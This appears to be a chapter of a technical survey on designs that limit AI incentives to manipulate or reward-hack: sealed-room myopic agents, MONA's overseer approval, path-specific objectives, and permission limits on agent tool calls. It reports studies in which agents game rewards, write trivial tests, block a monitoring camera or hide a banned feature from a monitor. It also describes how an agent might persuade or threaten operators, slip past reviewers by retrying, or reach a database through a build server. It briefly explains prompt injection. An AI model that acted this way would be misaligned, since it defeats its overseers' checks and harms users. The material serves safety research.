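An oracle that forecasts next year's profit can raise its score by influencing its readers, because it is scored after they have reacted. Designers can limit this incentive by making the score final before anyone outside hears the answer. The answer can still have effects later, but they can't raise the score. This works only for answers that someone can judge immediately, such as a proof or a research proposal, and not for forecasts, which can't be scored until the outcome is known.

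### An operator in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, turn this idea into a complete design. They call it a boxed myopic agent, where "myopic" means that the agent counts only the reward of the current episode. An episode works like this:

1. A human operator enters a room with the computer and starts the episode, which locks the door.
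2. The agent prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of turns.
3. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time. The episode ends before the door opens, and any turns that are left earn 0.
4. The operator leaves and can act on what the agent wrote. The rewards for that episode are already final.

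Suppose an episode has 10 turns and the operator usually gives a reward of 0.8 per turn, for a total of 8. If the agent persuades the operator on the fourth turn to rush out and do something for it, the episode ends and the agent gets only 3.2. Persuading the operator to leave lowers the agent's reward, whereas in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy model, the message that gets the oracle released earns the highest possible reward.

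Unlike ordinary boxing, this design confines the operator as well as the system. An operator with a phone could act on a message while the agent was still collecting rewards, and someone outside might then interfere with those rewards. Cohen and colleagues therefore put the operator, with nothing but clothes, in a glass box inside two concrete shells separated by near-vacuum. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in the vacuum rises, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. They consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's, and they think a nation or a large company could afford to build the installation.

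### What the agent has to believe

The room makes outside influence useless to the agent, but the agent acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. It starts with an enormous set of world models, programs that predict its next observation and reward, and plans with the one that is most probable given its experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, most often when the agent expects to learn a lot from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it needs the mentor less and less. The proof assumes that the agent's set includes the true model of the world.

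A model can predict perfectly and still be dangerous. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so one model might treat the reward as the number the operator gave, and another as the number in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. But an agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the stored number. A causal influence diagram of the room would not reveal this danger, because it shows what actually affects the reward, which may differ from what the agent believes.

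To favour the safer model, Cohen and colleagues penalise memory use. Each model may use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, to make predictions during an episode, but as many as it needs between episodes. Its initial probability is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about 1,000 times less probable at the start, and with β = 0.1, ten billion times. A model in which outside events can change the current rewards has to simulate the outside world during the episode, which takes extra cells. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can leave that work until later.

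They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. Their main assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. Given this, they prove that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent plans only with benign models) → 1 as β → 0

The proof combines three facts:

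- The model the agent plans with eventually becomes accurate.
- If β is small enough, this model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
- By assumption, an accurate model that wasn't benign would use more memory than the true one, so the agent's model must be benign.

### How much the theorem supports

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found the smallest neural network that did better than the median on each. Tasks described by more numbers tended to need wider networks, from 20 units for a task with 2 numbers to 400 for one with 24. But another task with 24 numbers needed 1,600 units, so the size of the environment isn't the only factor. They found no data comparing models of a room with models of the same room plus its surroundings, which is the comparison that matters. The assumption might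 also fail if slightly simplifying the model of the room freed enough memory for a crude model of the world outside.

The theorem covers the agent's long-run behavior and doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

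They also call the agent "wildly intractable", since it would have to compare programs that simulate the whole world. A practical version would probably be a trained network. If that network also cared about later episodes, as Hubinger fears it might, it could use the operator in one episode to prepare for the next, because operators leave the room and come back.

Even a truly myopic agent has a reason to be convincing, but it needs to be correct only if the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because once a proposal is found faulty, a better-informed team can go in to evaluate the next one, then ask the agent for the best argument against it. This works if people discover the fault before it does much harm, but a faulty drug or change to a power grid could do that harm before anyone noticed. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and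 colleagues, people could hardly tell which of their conversations contained false claims.

The agent could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can only act outside through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. But doing nothing would also mean giving up the answer the operator came for.

### Foresight from an overseer

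A sealed room suits a task that one person can judge in one sitting, but many useful tasks take longer and require the system to act in the world along the way. In a comment on the forum post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, Yudkowsky objected that an AI has to look far ahead to design something like a nanotechnology system, whose purpose lies in distant results. Building the AI from short-sighted parts doesn't change this, he argued, just as a computer can plan even though its transistors can't.

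*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large reward by looking only one step ahead. In the proof, the agent chooses between two actions that give no immediate reward. One leads to the large reward on the next step, and the other leads to nothing. If the agent's score for single steps slightly favours the second action, it misses the reward.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that the foresight should come from an overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards from now until the end of the episode. A MONA agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximises

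r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can spend as long as they like on this estimate, but must not base it on what actually happened afterwards.

In the proof's example, an overseer who could tell that one action led to M would approve of that action, and the agent would learn to take it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from each situation on, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

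The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't want. It is multi-step if it requires at least two actions, such as disabling an alarm and then taking the money.

Farquhar and colleagues use the control-incentive criterion to compare an ordinary agent with a MONA agent. When an ordinary agent acts, it has a control incentive over every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has one only over the immediate result of its action and the two rewards for that action, because later events can't affect those rewards. It therefore gains nothing by disabling the alarm unless the overseer approves of that step.

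### Three experiments

In their language model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same rewards under both training methods. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

The first task was writing and passing software tests. For each programming problem, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code counted ten times as much as the tests and received more reward for each test it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

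After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. It scored very well on its own tests and badly on a separate set written to check the solutions properly. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set, and its code for the sorting problem did sort the list. The pattern held across ten training runs of each kind.

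In the second task, a model decided on invented loan applications. Using the applicant's nationality would raise its reward, but the designers didn't want the model to use it, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent used nationality anyway without triggering the monitor. The MONA agent didn't use it and was right 70% of the time, which is about the best possible without that information.

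The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box was worth 1 point and each move lost the agent 0.01 points, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and score nearly 2 points instead of nearly 1. In data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent did this in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never did, and it did what the designers intended in 99.9% of games.

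When the researchers let the agent optimise over more moves, blocking the camera became more common. Without approval, agents that looked only a few moves ahead usually failed the task. The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. This is the best evidence that MONA removes the incentive and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering how to block the camera.

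But the approval in the game came from a program that already knew how to play as intended, so the experiment shows what happens with an excellent overseer, and most overseers won't be that good. The researchers also chose all three tasks because they are prone to reward hacking, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary work. When a commenter asked for such tests, one of the researchers replied that the team had found realistic multi-step training too difficult when they started and had since moved on to other projects.

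### Approval that looks at results

The overseer's estimate would be more accurate if it used real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a second model with fixed parameters make the final decision and using that decision's score as the approval. The agent went back to using nationality. It could no longer gain by preparing its own next step, but it could by influencing the second model's decision.

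A prediction market could cause the same problem without anyone observing an outcome. If traders noticed that a step would lead to a high score, they would bet on one even if the agent would get it by cheating. An overseer who used the market price as approval would then reward the cheating without knowing about it.

This rule conflicts with how many researchers now train agents. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes methods that give each step its own target but derive that target mainly from the final outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own attention, a record of which earlier text it drew on, to estimate which steps mattered for the final response. It then rewards or penalises those steps according to how the task ended. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results at every checkpoint and needed 29.9% fewer interactions. Each step gets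 its own reward, but the agent still gains by setting up a good result later, which MONA is supposed to prevent.

Judging steps without looking at the outcome takes a lot of human work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, mentions a model for grading mathematical reasoning that needed 800,000 human ratings of individual steps. Training a model to do the approving takes less. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid game, using two small models that estimated how likely each move was to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The difference between the estimates served as the approval.

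| Training in the grid game | Intended behaviour | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

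### What a one-step reward leaves open

MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that this sometimes happened, although the penalty for long code made it a poor strategy.

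Each answer from a question-answering system is one step, so flattery is also a single-step problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to improve users' well-being, points out that rewarding each turn of a conversation favours staying agreeable and keeping the conversation going. In one case it describes, a user under growing stress asked a chatbot for a sanity check, and the chatbot worked the request into the story they were building together. The harm built up over many turns even though the reward had a short horizon.

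The size of a step matters because if one step can be a 50-page plan, the agent can put a whole scheme into it and earn approval for all of it at once. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small to do unacceptable damage and small enough for the overseer to judge. They admit that this could severely restrict a very capable system.

The agent still has a control incentive over the approval, so it gains by making a step look better than it is. Commenters on the blog post worried that long training would produce steps that impressed the judges but achieved nothing. One reply suggested having AI systems argue for and against each step in front of a human judge, and marking down steps the human can't follow. It also pointed out that a system can probably deceive a person more easily about the result of several weeks' work than about one step. That is a good reason to prefer MONA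 to rewarding final results, but the overseer may still be easy to fool.

An agent limited to what its overseer understands won't learn good strategies that nobody can follow. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. In Go, this limit would only make the agent play worse, since the rules define winning exactly. The limit may be worth accepting when the reward is a poor measure of what people want, because then a baffling strategy that scores well may be a form of cheating. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers didn't yet need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

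There is no guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks. Each step towards one could happen to look good to the overseer. The agent might also have acquired aims that differ from its reward, and choose a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward this, but doesn't penalise it unless the overseer notices.

Developers could also reintroduce the long horizon by choosing between finished versions, as with the three profit predictors. If a company rewards every answer immediately but keeps whichever assistant its users return to most often, it favours any version that happens to make people dependent on it.

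## Counting influence only along intended causal paths

A short horizon removes every delayed effect from the reward, including the ones designers want. A tutoring system that plans a week of lessons should be rewarded for what the pupil knows by Friday, but not for making the pupil easier to please. Designers can keep the long horizon and exclude from the reward only the effects that run through something the system should not use, such as a person's opinions.

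### Ignoring one channel

Chris Olah came up with an early version of this approach, and Jessica Taylor helped to formalise it. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor (2016) considers an AI whose action may affect two quantities, B and C. The AI should maximise U(C), a score that depends on C, while ignoring whatever its action does to C through B. In Taylor's example, C is the reward the AI receives and B is the source code of the program that computes the reward, so the AI gains nothing by rewriting the code.

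To check whether the AI's present behaviour d is optimal, compare it with an alternative d′:

1. Draw an action from d and note the value of B that would follow it.
2. Draw another action from d′, and work out C as if the AI had taken this action but B had kept the value from step 1.
3. Average U(C) over many such draws. The result is the score of d′, written v_d(d′).

The present behaviour is optimal if no alternative scores higher than d. Taylor illustrates this with an AI that can make paperclips and has a shutdown button. The AI scores a point per paperclip if the button stays up, and scores points for shutting down if the button goes down.

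| Action | Score if the button stays up | Score if the button goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button, because that earns 9 and no other action earns more than 5. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the AI always makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it would have scored more by shutting down. If it always shuts down, people don't press the button, and it would have scored more by making paperclips. The only optimal behaviour is to toss a fair coin between these two actions. Under the rule, each then scores 5 on average, against 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it, so the AI has no reason to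 tamper with the button. But its real score is always 0, because people press the button exactly when the AI makes paperclips.

A commenter on Taylor's post found another problem. Suppose the button goes down if a coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin before it makes either a paperclip, worth, say, 3 if the button goes down, or a staple, worth 2 if it doesn't. The AI should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. Under Taylor's rule it always makes a paperclip and averages 1.5, because the rule draws B independently of the coin the AI has seen. Such an AI would also ignore signs that people were about to shut it down.

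Part of the problem is that step 1 takes B from the AI's own behaviour, which makes the definition circular. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, points out that treating B as independent of the action still requires an assumption about which actions B responds to. One option is to fix that assumption in advance, for example by giving B the value it would have after an immediate shutdown. The button then stays up in the calculation, and the AI makes ten paperclips. When people press the real button, the AI has no reason to stop them.

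### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, built a general method on a default of this kind, three years before the work on MONA. They start by splitting the world into a part that designers can safely write rewards for and a part they call delicate. A state is delicate if it has two properties:

- It is subtle, meaning that it is hard to say in a reward which values are good.
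- It is manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily cause harm.

A person's political beliefs are an example, because there may be no proper ranking of beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. A state can also be subtle for legal reasons, such as a share price, which it would be market manipulation to influence on purpose. The reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, a system that altered the program could also remove the penalty for altering it.

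Farquhar and colleagues remove the system's reason to influence such states instead of trying to write a better reward for them. This makes the system safe only if the state has a third property, stability, which means that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable, manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes users type a confirmation before deleting their files protects against accidental deletion but not against someone who means to delete the files.

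### The path-specific objective

Write Z for the delicate state and ā for a default action that the designers choose. The path-specific objective gives a candidate action a the value

V(a) = 𝔼[return after a, with Z as it would have been after ā]

The action still affects the reward through everything except Z. In a causal influence diagram, excluding the effects through Z amounts to deleting the arrows into Z from the action and the rest of the state. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the system has no control incentive over Z under Everitt and colleagues' test.

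Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river, and the agent has three possible actions:

- The long way always works, but the ice cream melts, so it earns 1.
- The short way earns 10 if the person is in the river and achieves nothing if the person is on the path.
- Barging earns nothing itself but pushes the person into the river.

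The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. A path-specific agent evaluates the same plan as if the person were still on the path. The short way would then be blocked and the plan worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way, which is worth 1.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with a penalty of 11 for barging |
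|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In a case this simple, the designers could add the penalty. The last column stands for what they really care about, which they could not write down for a delicate state. A good path-specific agent will therefore often score badly on the reward it is given.

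The last row shows a strength of the method. The agent sometimes barges the person into the river by accident, and it then takes the short way. It uses the person's current position as its default, so it responds to changes it did not plan, unlike the AI that ignored the coin. But it has no reason to pull the person out of the river, because its objective neither rewards nor penalizes the person's position.

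### Choosing and estimating the default

Somebody has to estimate what the delicate state would have been after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways.

| Method | Where the default value comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation in which a fixed, trusted policy acts in place of the system | A good model of the whole situation |
| State baseline | A rule for how the state tends to change by itself | Knowledge of its natural course |
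| Fixed state | Its value at the start | A record of that value, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the others rougher substitutes. Whichever method designers use, the estimate must not depend on the action being evaluated or on anything that action affects. If the estimate follows what actually happens, the objective becomes the ordinary one again and the incentive returns. An inaccurate estimate that meets this condition may lead to poor decisions, but it does not bring the incentive back.

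Experiments alone cannot provide the estimate when an action has effects over several steps, because one variable may have to take two values at once. Suppose a news site can open a visit with a film review or with its default, a weather report. Whether the user stays is ordinary state, but staying changes the user's opinions, which are delicate. To evaluate the review, the site needs to know what a user who stayed because of the review would click on if they had the opinions they would have had after the weather report.

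Suppose half of all users would stay after the review and half would stay after the weather report. A later click requires a user to stay after the review and to hold an opinion that only staying after the weather report would have produced. If the same people stay in both cases, half of all users click. If everyone who stays in one case leaves in the other, nobody clicks. An experiment can't tell these possibilities apart, because each visit can have only one opening. A simulator can, because it can rerun the same simulated user with the same random numbers. Outside a simulator, designers need further assumptions about how staying after one opening relates to staying after the other.

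### The counterfactual oracle as a one-step case

An oracle that gives a single answer avoids this difficulty. For the company on course to earn 6, the readers' decisions are the delicate state, and the default is that nobody reads the answer. The answer then cannot affect the reward through its readers, as in the counterfactual oracle that Everitt and colleagues diagrammed in 2019. When the answer is erased, nobody reads it, so the operators can observe the default instead of estimating it.

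Without erasures, as in Holtman's design, the default has to be estimated. Last year's published results would be a poor source, because last year's forecast influenced them. If the designers used the previous year's results as the default every year, the forecast would rise towards the self-consistent value of 10.5, even though no single answer was ever rewarded for its effect on readers.

Everitt and colleagues' recommender fits the same pattern. It uses the fixed-state default, earning reward for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. Farquhar and colleagues show that some proposals to prevent reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, also amount to holding a delicate state at a default value.

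### The simulated news feed

Choosing between finished versions of a system can reintroduce a long horizon that training left out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked which changes to training reveal it.

In one test, a learner plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting earns an extra half point immediately, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. A learner trained only on the present reward should always defect, and under ordinary training learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. With large populations and frequent replacement,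 learners often cooperated, even though the reward had not changed. A simple learning method without this selection also ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

They also built a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program picks a user type, and a small neural network chooses the top article. Users become more interested in whatever the network shows them, and those who already like the topic become more likely to return. The network can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

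Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the user base faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a developer who tested only weak versions would have missed the problem.

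Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving learners between parallel copies of the world. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its world, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. This worked in the simple tests, with a few exceptions, but not in the news feed. The copies diverged, so a learner moved into a world whose users differed from those it had learned about.

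Farquhar and colleagues reused the news feed example. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which recommenders survive so that it counted the clicks users would have given if their interests had followed a default course. Under the policy baseline, interests changed as they would with random recommendations. Under the state baseline, each user type's favourite topic slowly became more popular with that type, and under the fixed state, interests stayed as they were at the start.

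Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly changed, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced the drift early on but led to more of it by the end.

These are early results from toy models. The network had one layer of 100 units, and the simulated users followed a short formula that the researchers knew. A policy baseline is easy to compute when the program can replay simulated users under random recommendations. For a real service, somebody would first have to build an accurate model of its users.

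### Why the drift continued

Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests in this simulation. Each time a user type sees a topic, the program adds 0.003 to its interest in that topic and then rescales all ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. A user type that is equally interested in every topic starts at 0.32 for each. After 100 articles on one topic, its interest in that topic rises to about 0.56 and its interest in each of the others falls to about 0.28.

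An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the topic they like most, whether or not it has an incentive to change them, because people click on what they like. The path-specific objective removed the extra drift that came from selecting recommenders for having changed their users, but not the drift that comes from recommending well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe the simulated users as unstable and conclude that removing the control incentive is not enough to make such a system safe.

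The ice cream example can fail in the same way. In an invented version, the short path is wide enough for two, but an agent running along it knocks the person into the river half the time. With the person's position held at its default, the short path still earns 10, so the path-specific agent takes it. The agent gains nothing from the fall but has no reason to avoid it.

One response is to penalise the system for any change to the delicate state. Krueger and colleagues warn against rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences unchanged, because good arguments and evidence also change them. An oracle with such a penalty might score best by telling people nothing they didn't already believe. The path-specific objective lets the oracle inform people, but does not stop it from misleading them by accident.

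### Side effects that look like manipulation

Some side effects are worse than accidents because the system has an incentive to cause them. *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) discusses a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them equipment. One sword is much flashier and more expensive than another but no more useful. A new player who loses to somebody with the flashy sword comes to overrate it and buys it. Holding the player's opinion of the swords at its original value removes the game's incentive to change it. If the rest of what the player learns is the same either way, the game then has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy sword.

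The repair works less well if whatever changes the player's opinion also changes something the objective still counts. Suppose that losing to the flashy sword also teaches players how to fight with it, and that players are more likely to buy a weapon they know how to use. The objective leaves out the change in opinion but still counts the change in skill, so the game again chooses that opponent and the player again ends up with an inflated opinion of the sword. Carey, Langlois and colleagues had already warned in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that the absence of an incentive means little if other variables can act as proxies.

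Everitt replied to Armstrong and Gorman that he and his colleagues agreed and had renamed their concept "instrumental control incentive" to separate it from control as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than the term "side effect" suggests, because the system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), adds the broader concept of an impact incentive, which covers influence on a variable whether or not the system gains from it.

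Besides the player's opinion, designers could hold other variables at their defaults, such as the player's skill. Holtman pointed out in a comment on the same post that each addition also weakens the system's ability to do its job. If nothing the player learns counts toward its objective, the game might as well choose opponents at random.

Holtman still thought the method useful. In his example, a site plans a series of five posts, and a user leaves the first time they don't click. Posts about cats get a click half the time. The first post about pandas gets a click 40% of the time, but it makes the user so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97. If the site estimates clicks as if the user's opinions never changed, its estimate for pandas is 0.66, so it chooses cats rather than trying to change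 the user's taste. But if every available post changes people's opinions, the site will change them whatever its objective.

### Whether people's beliefs are stable

The safety of a path-specific oracle thus depends on whether its readers can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be relatively stable, since most people can think critically when exposed to many competing influences. They add that a single example can show that a state is unstable, but how to prove that a state is stable remains an open problem.

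The persuasion experiments give mixed evidence on whether people's beliefs are stable. Nearly all of the effect of a conversation faded within several months, which is consistent with stability. But the flattering assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested made people less willing to apologise, though nobody had instructed the assistants to do this. And when millions of people consult the same system, its mistakes can shift all their beliefs in the same direction, which weakens the case for expecting those beliefs to stay stable.

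### Whether the default is good for people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question the default itself in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which covers people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI. They group the path-specific objective with methods that judge an AI by the preferences people would have had without it, and find two weaknesses.

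An AI that serves the preferences people would develop without its influence cannot aim to improve on their natural development, although this is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. It can still push people away from that development. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If left alone, he never pursues it, so he always keeps the ambition. An AI that serves this preference will urge him to become a poet, and once he is one, he hates it.

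Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive to influence, because every optimal strategy changes the man's preferences. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the AI has no such incentive, because it gains only from the poetry being written, not from the change in his preferences. The two papers would predict the same behaviour, and the difference in terms hardly matters for the man.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones is their own rule, which permits an AI's behaviour only if it does at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them constantly if he came to believe in them. Showing him any would be worse than inaction by his original preferences,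 so the rule permits only inaction. An oracle that follows this rule could not answer any question if the reader's present and future selves would disagree about the value of the answer.

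## Tool calls as the permitted interface

Changing an agent's objective requires control over its training. A company that builds a product on another firm's model usually lacks that control, so it limits the agent by deciding which tool calls its own software will carry out.

### From text to action

A tool call begins as text. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that calculates invoices.

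1. The software around the model, which developers call a harness, sends the model the request and a description of each tool. The description lists the tool's arguments, the details that the model has to fill in.
2. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names one tool and supplies its arguments. To edit a file, these would be the file's location and the new text.
3. The harness checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form and that its permission rules allow the call.
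4. If they do, the harness makes the edit, using the access rights of the account it runs under.
5. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or a final answer.

A model that makes tool calls only writes text, as an oracle does, but its text goes first to a program rather than to a person who can doubt or ignore it. The program checks whether the call is permitted, not whether it is wise. The call also takes effect immediately. By the time anyone reads the record of a file edit, the file has changed, and the agent may have made twenty more calls that build on the change. Operators also can't hide a call as they would hide a counterfactual oracle's answer, because a call that isn't carried out has no result to score.

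One advantage of having a program read the output first is that an AI system can't flatter or persuade it, as AI systems did with many people in the persuasion experiments. If the harness allows edits only in one folder, it blocks edits anywhere else, however good the argument for them.

### The usual limits

The simplest limit is a list of allowed tools. An agent that has tools for reading and editing files, but none for sending email, can't send email through the harness. Developers can also restrict the arguments, for example so that the editing tool accepts only files in one folder. Both limits work badly with general-purpose tools. A tool that runs any command the model types is only one entry on the list, but it can do whatever the computer can do. A rule that searches commands for forbidden words fails if the model can write the same command without those words.

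Isolation restricts what a command can reach, whatever its wording. The harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, a separate or simulated computer that holds only the files the task needs and has little or no connection to anything else. This is boxing applied to tool calls. The protection depends on the sandbox having no flaws, and the results have to leave the sandbox eventually to be useful.

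Human approval puts a person back between the text and the action. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. At 15 seconds each, the requests take up 50 minutes of the reviewer's day, and a harmful one turns up about every 50 days. A perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of requests, and one who presses "yes" without reading approves 100%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is either careful or careless. A better test is to include requests that the tester knows are harmful and count how many the reviewer refuses.

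Approval of tool calls is less reliable when the agent can retry. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and the agent can rephrase and resubmit refused ones, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming each attempt has the same chance. The harness can prevent this by stopping the agent after a refusal. Requiring approval only for important calls would let the reviewer give each request more attention, but somebody has to decide in advance which calls are important, and a series of calls can be harmful even if each one is unimportant.

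### Sequences of permitted calls

An agent with n permitted calls and k steps can produce n^k sequences. With 10 calls and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰. Even if the designers have checked all ten calls, checking every sequence at one minute each would take about 190 trillion years. Armstrong and O'Rourke's designers, who trusted every 5-bit message but not every pair of them, had a small version of this problem. Ten calls is also a low estimate, because when a tool accepts free text, each different text makes a different call, and a single line of 80 keyboard characters has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible forms.

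The number of possible call sequences isn't evidence that any of them is harmful. Designers can rule out a harm without listing sequences if every permitted call preserves a property that excludes the harm, whatever state the call starts from. Programmers call such a property an invariant. For example, if an agent's tools only read files, no sequence of calls changes them.

Many ordinary limits on single tool calls don't limit what a series of calls can do. With a limit of $100 per payment, an agent can spend $5,000 in 50 payments. If the harness instead keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would take it above $500, the agent can't spend more than $500, however it splits the payments. Combinations of reading and sending are harder to limit. An agent that may read the company's files and write to customers can send a customer a confidential file in two permitted steps. A check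 of the outgoing message alone can't catch this reliably, because it doesn't cover what the agent read beforehand.

### Files that other software runs

The same gap appears in a common arrangement for coding agents. In this invented case, the agent fixing the invoice program may only read and edit files in the project folder. It can't run commands or use the network.

Like many software projects, this one has a build server, a program that picks up every change and runs the project's tests. The server runs whatever the test files contain, using its own access rights, which include the password to the customer database. The agent writes a test that clears out old records before it starts, and by mistake the test clears the real database. Every edit passed the harness's check, and the agent never left its folder. As a causal influence diagram, the case looks like this:

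edit → test file → build server → customer database

The permission rule governs only the edit. In effect, the agent has the access rights of every program that will run what it writes.

The company can run the tests in a sandbox that doesn't contain the password, or stop the agent from editing test files. It can also have a person review each finished change before the build server picks it up. The reviewer then sees fifty edits as a single change, which they wouldn't if they approved each call separately. One path remains, because customers will run the invoice program. The company can't block that path, since it is fixing the bug so that customers can use the program.

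### Permission that depends on where data came from

An agent's calls also depend on what it reads. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. A list of allowed tools doesn't prevent this if the attacker only needs tools that are on it.

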